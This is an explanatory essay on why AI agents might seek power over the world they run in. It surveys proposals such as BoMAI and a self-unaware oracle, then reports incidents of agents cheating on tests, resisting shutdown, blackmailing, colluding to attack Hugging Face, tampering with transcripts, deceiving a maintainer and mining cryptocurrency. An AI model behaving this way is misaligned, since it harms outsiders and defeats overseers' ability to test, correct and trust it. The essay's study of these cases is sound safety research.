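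Cohen and colleagues try to make BoMAI reject such hypotheses. Each of its world-models can use only ℓ memory cells for calculations during an episode, but has unlimited memory between episodes. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens has less to compute during the episode. If it needs 1,000 cells and a model that tracks outside events needs 1,010, the second model's initial weight is about a thousandth of the first's when β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth when β is 0.1.

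Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. BoMAI plans with whichever model it finds most probable. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than a true model. As tentative support, they observe that among programs that scored above the median on a public set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This is only weak evidence about models of a room and the world around it.

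The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A human mentor, who chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, can teach it this. These episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn from them, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

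BoMAI could still present a convincing but wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous, since the operators can discover the mistake and ask for arguments against the next answer. They are more concerned that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to harm the outside world, but note that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing. The operator's ability to leave is a good defence against an open threat, but works less well against advice that the operator doesn't realise is harmful.

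BoMAI can't be built as defined, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. But it shows that a very capable agent could have accurate beliefs about our world without having any use for power over it.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

Byrnes's 2019 proposal, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, removes the self-model instead. The system learns to predict missing parts of a huge collection of data and builds a model of the world in which nothing is marked as "me". It might run on a supercomputer in Mexico and know from the news that the supercomputer hosts an AI project, without concluding that it is that project. To find a cure for cancer, people would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years, then test the treatment it describes.

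Byrnes argues that a system that doesn't know it is a physical calculation can't plan to protect itself or manipulate anyone. It might still predict its own behaviour from news reports, as it would anyone else's, so he suggests asking for scenarios in which the inventors have no access to AI oracles. A later essay, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, calls the proposal a rather extreme example of a wider possibility, that learning by prediction produces more or less a bare world-model by default and that its predictions are incidental to the system's purpose.

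In the discussion of the proposal, Byrnes distinguishes what a program does as an algorithm from what it does as a physical machine. A brilliant chess move is an arbitrary pattern of transistors in the real world, and a pattern that sent out manipulative radio signals would be meaningless in chess. A self-unaware system could repeat a real-world action that happened to work, but it couldn't use foresight to choose one. He thinks only choosing actions by foresight is unusually dangerous.

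A critic answered with a hypothetical program that tries to fill memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a security flaw that lets it write outside its own memory. Later it finds the network and learns that certain requests, which also overwhelm other computers, return many zeros. It continues this way until it floods the Earth with deadly radiation, without ever representing a computer or a person.

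The critic admitted that this would take a lot of luck. If the disaster needs four accidents, each with a chance of one in a thousand, a program that doesn't keep its successes will have all four together only once in a trillion tries. If each accident brings more zeros and the program repeats whatever worked, it needs about 4,000 tries on average. The story is therefore less far-fetched than it sounds, as long as each accident brings more zeros by itself. A predictor that never acts on the world while it learns would have few chances to accumulate such accidents.

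Other critics doubted that anyone could build the oracle. A system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it affects the world, and nobody can tell in advance whether a predictor will learn this in training. Byrnes first claimed that any fixed calculation with no further input would be self-unaware, but withdrew the claim. He hoped engineers could keep information about the system separate from its world-model and verify the separation.

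One commenter thought that the danger lies in a system choosing its outputs by their predicted consequences, not in its self-knowledge. Writing "I am running on this computer" into the memory of a system that only reports predictions wouldn't make it an agent. How a system chooses its outputs seems a better test than whether it has a concept of "me", since AlphaGo lacks that concept and still chooses its moves by their predicted consequences.

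### Caring about the rule or the result

A framework called *Cartesian world models* sorts agents by what they value. It draws a boundary between agent and environment, and then lists what lies on either side and what crosses it: states of the environment, observations, states of the agent and actions. A *consequential* agent values some of these. Its utility may depend on how many paperclips exist, for example, or on what it sees. A *structural* agent values the rule by which it turns its internal states into actions. It chooses

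$$d^*=\arg\max_d U(d),\qquad a=d^*(i),$$

where *d* is a possible rule, *U*(*d*) is how much the agent values it, *i* is the agent's present internal state and *a* is the action that the best rule prescribes. The agent never asks what *a* will bring about.

Suppose the sweeping robot wants approval from a supervisor. It can sweep, which earns a score of 1, or give a moving speech about its suffering, which earns 10. A consequential agent gives the speech. A structural agent adopts whichever rule the supervisor would rate highest on inspection. The supervisor would give "sweep when dirty" a 1 and "beg for high marks" a 0, so this agent sweeps. This approach resembles decoupled approval, which inspired the example. The robot could still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

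A structural agent may need to know which questions it will face, so the effects of its answers can matter to it again. Suppose it values giving the same answers as a certain person, and does so on 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, it matches the person 79.5% of the time. If it pretends to be unable to answer hard questions, people may ask only easy ones, which would raise its average to 99%. It has a reason to pretend only if it regards its rule as influencing what people ask.

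The boundary between the agent and its surroundings is also an acknowledged simplification in the framework. An agent might learn that it is made of the same material as its surroundings and start to regard the whole universe as itself. Valuing its own rule would then amount to valuing a state of the world. It is mildly reassuring that people went on acting much as before after learning that they are made of atoms.

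### Which goal training produces

Two bridge-designing programs may submit the same designs throughout training, even though one has the goal of building strong bridges in the abstract world and the other has the goal of producing a large number in the computer's memory. Because they earn the same scores, training on those scores doesn't favor either program. They behave differently only when they get a chance to alter the memory. If that chance comes only after training, the outcome depends on which goal the training method happened to produce.

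The essay about AlphaGo suggests that training will usually produce the harmless goal. A system that did well in the simulation only to break out later would have a strange, conditional objective that nothing in training would select for. On this view, people have to reward a system for affecting our world from the start to get one that tries to do so.

Human history is a reason to doubt that an agent's goals would stay confined to a simulated world. Evolution never selected people for caring about strangers on the other side of the planet or events centuries ahead, yet some people devote their lives to both. An essay on goals and agency argues that AI systems could develop large goals in the same way, because an agent's goals are expressed in its concepts, and concepts can apply to new cases. An AI designer that learned to want strong bridges in a simulation might, without any hidden plan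 to escape, want them in our world too once it found out that our world had rivers.

The same essay doesn't treat this as inevitable. It describes agency as a set of abilities that training has to develop, including understanding that one is part of the world, making long plans and judging them by their large-scale effects. A system that learned only from third-person descriptions might become very knowledgeable and still lack most of these abilities. But companies will want AI that can do long, open-ended jobs such as running a business, and will train for them. A commenter on the self-unaware oracle similarly argued that a superintelligence picked at random would probably not care about atoms or about being unplugged, but that people have economic reasons to build systems that model and act on the real world.

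It would help to know which goals training tends to favour when several fit equally well. *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* proposes that researchers predict which goal a model will pursue, such as approaching purple objects, based on which is more natural for the training method, and then check. The author would want to see many successful predictions before trusting a claim that a powerful model won't simply seek high scores. That demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to anyone confident that the bridge designer will pursue the number in memory.

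### Finding out about the simulation

Another way to discover an agent's goal is to offer it a fake chance to escape. This works only if the agent can't tell that the chance is fake. Some AI researchers have suggested training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until the AI can never be sure it has reached the real world. It might then behave well indefinitely in case its makers are watching.

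Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their book. They expect a capable AI to recognise reality with great confidence. They argue that reality would be the first environment the AI had encountered that explains how the AI came to exist, with simple laws of physics, a species that could have built it, and far more computing power than it needs to run. And if a superintelligent AI made an extremely clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades might follow within a day, which its makers would find very hard to fake. As evidence that today's systems already notice some tests, they cite the independent evaluator METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach.

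Even a small chance of being in a simulation can deter an agent that has little to gain from seizing control. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 90 if it cooperates, 100 if it seizes control of the real world, and 0 if it tries this in a simulation and its makers delete it. A 10% chance of being in a simulation is enough to deter it. If cooperating is worth only 1, the chance has to be 99%. The method would therefore work best on agents that already expect to do fairly well by cooperating, provided that tests are hard to recognise.

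Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether an AI might spare humanity in case more advanced beings are simulating our whole universe. They reply that the AI would have no reason to think such beings care what happens to us, and that the beings might just as easily object if it let us live. Taking the resources we control would be a much more certain benefit. This argument is persuasive about unknown beings outside the universe, but it doesn't apply to human testers, because an AI trained on human writing would have a good idea of what they would punish.

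*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* proposes the opposite deception. The AI would grow up in a virtual world believing, with good reason, that it was human. Its makers would have to keep out any knowledge that contradicted this belief, and the shortcuts they took to make the simulation affordable might leave traces that the AI could find.

If a simulated bridge designer learned about the computer that runs it, its response would depend on its goal. With a purely abstract goal, it could learn everything about the computer and still have no use for the information. But if it wanted strong bridges wherever there are rivers, it would have a reason to build them in the much larger world outside the simulation.

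## What AI agents have done on the machines they run on

Most AI agents in use in 2026 are language models that can run commands on a computer. They learned about computers from text before they ran any commands, so unlike the simulated bridge designer, they don't have to discover that computers exist. Since 2025, researchers have seen such agents cheat on tests, resist being switched off, break into another company's servers and mine cryptocurrency. Only some of this behaviour depends on the agent being part of the world it acts on.

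### A model, a runtime and a sandbox

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a split between the model, which only produces text, and the software around it, called the *runtime*. The runtime carries out any commands in the text, adds the results to the model's next input, stores the agent's memory, and enforces the agent's permissions.

Such an agent is usually only partly embedded in the environment it can change. The model usually runs in a data centre that the agent's commands can't reach. The commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that also holds the agent's files and often part of the system that scores its work. The agent can sometimes reach parts of the runtime too. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may lose its notes, and one that stops the wrong process may end its own run, but neither action can damage the model.

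The paper predicts that the division between model and runtime will weaken. Models trained on long sequences of tool use learn for themselves when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors. The same training can teach them to exploit gaps in their reward signal or in the runtime's checks. The paper also warns that small changes to a prompt or a tool's format can change an agent's behaviour considerably, so the exact wording of a test matters in every experiment on these agents.

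### What agents know about their situation

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in, including whether someone is testing it. It is these systems' form of self-model, and it can be detailed in some respects and mistaken in others. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment".

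In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind warned Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the middle of a task, that its machine was about to shut down. They then had the same model classify its reasoning, and checked a sample by hand. Of the runs in which the model didn't comply at once, 33% included reasoning about whether the warning was part of the real challenge. When the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance, there were fewer such runs, but the share that included this reasoning rose to 89%.

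These figures concern only whether the model suspected a test, not whether it understood how its hardware works. But they show that its behaviour in a test may be a response to the test, which makes it harder to predict what it would do if it thought the threat was real.

### Cheating on the test

METR normally measures a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

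| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

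The model exploited the scorer, which was a reward channel within its reach. For the reasons Turner gave, this doesn't establish that the model cared about its score.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. A later model that cheated much less might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This caution is sensible, but it makes the evidence hard to use, since both more and less cheating could be bad news. Only someone with access to the training process could tell whether such a model had stopped cheating or learned to hide it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

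### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached its internal systems and private data.

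Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already knew what their flag was, but thought a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. These agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to get past it.

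Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label every motive that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents, sampled from those that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In this sample, 97 agents were labelled as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or credentials. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had little time to check these labels. GPT-5.6 Sol produced them, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

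According to the investigators, OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts, so agents that knew their flag could have got full marks by submitting it. They did far more work than their score required because, after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they falsely believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. A more accurate model of themselves, or at least of their own reward channel, would have removed their main reason to attack anyone.

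The agents knew more about other parts of their situation. Some considered deleting the logs in their sandbox, but correctly concluded that these were not the real record and that the model's memory of the run did not depend on them. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% succeeded in a small way, so that the record of a command or its result no longer matched what had happened. Of all these cases, this comes closest to an agent altering its own machinery, because the agents changed part of the software that carried out their actions. Some early attempts went wrong and left agents unable to use their tools, or ended their runs.

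Several features of the test made all this more likely. The task was to hack something, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents could succeed only by cheating. Most of the attackers were copies of an experimental model that Wijk and colleagues call "highly persistent", which OpenAI never intended to release. Some had large enough computing budgets to run for days.

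None of these conditions included an instruction to attack another company. The agents' instructions said to use only the intended flaw, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task. One dismissed its own objection, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to let a third agent email a dataset's owner because it considered the email social engineering. The third agent obeyed. Such restraint was rare. Wijk and colleagues found that three to six agents considered alerting a person and none tried.

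### Acting on the live internet

Later the same month, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did approach strangers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks that the institute uses to test hacking skill. AISI ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

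In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

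Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' 44. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to such behaviour, a split at least this uneven in Mythos 5's direction would have occurred about 2% of the time.

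AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

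According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete their task. That makes these cases of instrumental exploitation, but being embedded in their environment had little to do with it. None of the agents tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. They mostly sent text and files to people and other programs, which Ofer's sales chatbot could also have done without being embedded. Being embedded may have helped in one way, because an agent that can leave accounts and files behind can pass its progress on to later agents.

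### Being switched off

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine it was using. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

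The Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, so saving its answers or submitting them early counted as a failure, as did real attempts to stop the shutdown. The table gives the share of compliant runs out of 1,000 for each version.

| Version of the test | Compliance |
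|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply with a shutdown warning | 84% |
| Instructions say that complying comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

Their clarified instructions also removed the resistance in o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than any drive to survive. The model had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, and the instructions didn't make clear which mattered more. The researchers acknowledge that a mild preference for survival might still exist, and that resistance could return in a different test.

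Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording in their own setup and found it less effective than theirs. But a Palisade researcher later agreed that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete tasks, and said Palisade had never claimed otherwise.

An agent that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what the hazard argument predicts. Its incentive should disappear once the work is complete, as it did in the last row of the table. A critic of the DeepMind analysis similarly thought that an agent didn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it could work out the value of staying on afresh in every session. He thought the models recognised that staying on would help but gave more weight to a clear instruction.

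One of the DeepMind researchers replied that this difference matters a great deal. If an agent takes its goals from its instructions, people can add an instruction that overrides the rest. That would not work on an agent with its own goals that persisted between sessions. The shutdown tests give his view limited support. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that model and wording is unlikely to be above 0.3%. The Hugging Face attack supports his critic, because those agents had clear instructions about which flaw to use and worked around them. But the instructions presented using that flaw as a condition for passing the test, and the agents treated the condition as an obstacle, since nobody had told them that staying within the rules mattered more than passing.

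Another experiment from 2025 fits the task-completion account less easily. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned that another system would replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Most of the models blackmailed him, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others doubted that the replacement really shared their aims. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mix of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup.

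### Agents that gave up their runs

The Hugging Face agents provide unplanned evidence about survival. To learn more about the scorer or the sandbox, they needed volunteers for experiments that might end the volunteer's run. They usually recruited agents that had little computing budget left or that thought they would be disqualified because of how they had seen a flag. One agent in the second group still had a very large budget and hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

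This fits the view that an agent values running only for what it can still achieve by it, and is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to keep running. The agent that set up the message board also passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Having a successor that could continue the work gave the agent less reason to keep itself running, as the replacement did in the earlier hazard example.

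Some volunteers seem to have cared about more than their own scores. One wrote that it would not be around to see the results of its experiment but that going ahead would be "altruistic". Wijk and colleagues also saw pressure on reluctant agents. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, another urged it to honour its commitment, saying the information would save hundreds of others.

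The agents also learned about danger from each other. In one early experiment, an agent volunteered to try to make its sandbox reset and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings that the loss was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. The group became much more cautious about forcing resets. Later, agents backed up their notes on the message board and built an automatic system to record when resets occurred. Unlike AIXI watching an anvil flatten another robot, these agents could apply another agent's failure to themselves, because they knew they were all running in similar sandboxes.

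A University of California study found the opposite tendency, with models acting to keep one another running. Fortune (2026) reports that they did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this from human writing about protecting other people, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The Hugging Face agents also tried to help their peers, even if that meant ending individual runs. If both groups learned to help other agents, the same habit could lead them to save a peer in one setting and sacrifice one in another.

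### Taking computing power

The main case is ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write and repair software. The team's technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a system that runs many sandboxes at once and trains the agent by reinforcement learning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training, which set off security alarms. The researchers ruled out hidden instructions or other outside manipulation, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*.

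According to the passages of the paper quoted by Tom's Hardware, ROME diverted processors from training, though neither its instructions nor its tasks called for this. The mining therefore used computing power meant to improve the agent, whereas according to the argument for self-improvement, an agent will gather processors to think with. Mining could in principle be a first step towards buying more processors, but it is weak evidence of any plan because it didn't help with the task.

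The researchers attributed the mining to "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools by itself (TodayOnChain, *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*). The phrase leaves unclear whether the mining served a goal, since an instrumental action does and a side effect need not. Another possible explanation is imitation. The internet contains many accounts of intruders who take over servers to mine cryptocurrency, and a model trained on such text might do the same when it has free access to a powerful machine.

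The Hugging Face agents took over a sandbox that a customer had deployed on an outside cloud service, and used it mainly to access the internet more freely. This is resource acquisition as Omohundro and Bostrom describe it, though an agent outside the environment would also have had a use for a better connection. Neither ROME nor any other agent described here gathered processors to think faster or better, so these incidents don't directly support that part of the case for embeddedness.

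### Reasoning or habit

An agent that reasons instrumentally takes an action because it expects the action to help, while one that acts from habit does what worked in training or what its training text describes, even if that no longer helps. The two can look the same in a single incident, but they should respond differently when the facts change.

In the shutdown tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when shutdown no longer interfered with its task, which suggests that its resistance had been a means to an end. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents acted on their beliefs about the scorer, some of which were false. One agent does not appear to have been tampering out of habit. It had prepared a program to interfere with the scoring of its own run, but removed it a few minutes before submitting, after estimating the benefit at less than 5% and the risk of failing its task at perhaps more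 than 20%.

These examples depend partly on what the models wrote while they were working. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cautions that such reasoning can be plausible without matching the calculation behind an action. METR reports that OpenAI avoids training its models on the content of their reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. That makes the transcripts better evidence but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A change in a model's behaviour when its situation changes is stronger evidence than what it writes.

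Some of this behaviour also looks habitual. OpenAI has disclosed that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, two months before the attack. If this raised their scores, training would have reinforced it. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with one another, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it, often without considering whether it would help with their own task. ROME's mining and the blackmail by models without an explicit goal are also easier to explain as learned patterns than as plans.

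The two explanations can be true of the same agent. Training may have given a model the habit of looking for another way to pass whenever the intended way fails, and applying that habit in a new environment takes reasoning. Such an agent would need no lasting goal about the physical world, because its instructions would supply a goal for each session. The habit would determine how far it went to achieve that goal. This seems to be the best explanation of the Hugging Face and AISI cases, where the agents persisted at tasks that served no purpose for them outside the test.

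It is hard to judge from these incidents whether agents would be as persistent in ordinary work, because most come from tests that asked for hacking, and all are cases that somebody noticed and published. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

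Researchers could learn more by rerunning the same agents and changing one condition at a time. They could give the ExploitGym agents only solvable tasks, tell them truthfully how the scorer works, or tell them that following the rules matters more than passing. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no access to the main model behind the attack, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not include how training had produced its behaviour. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.
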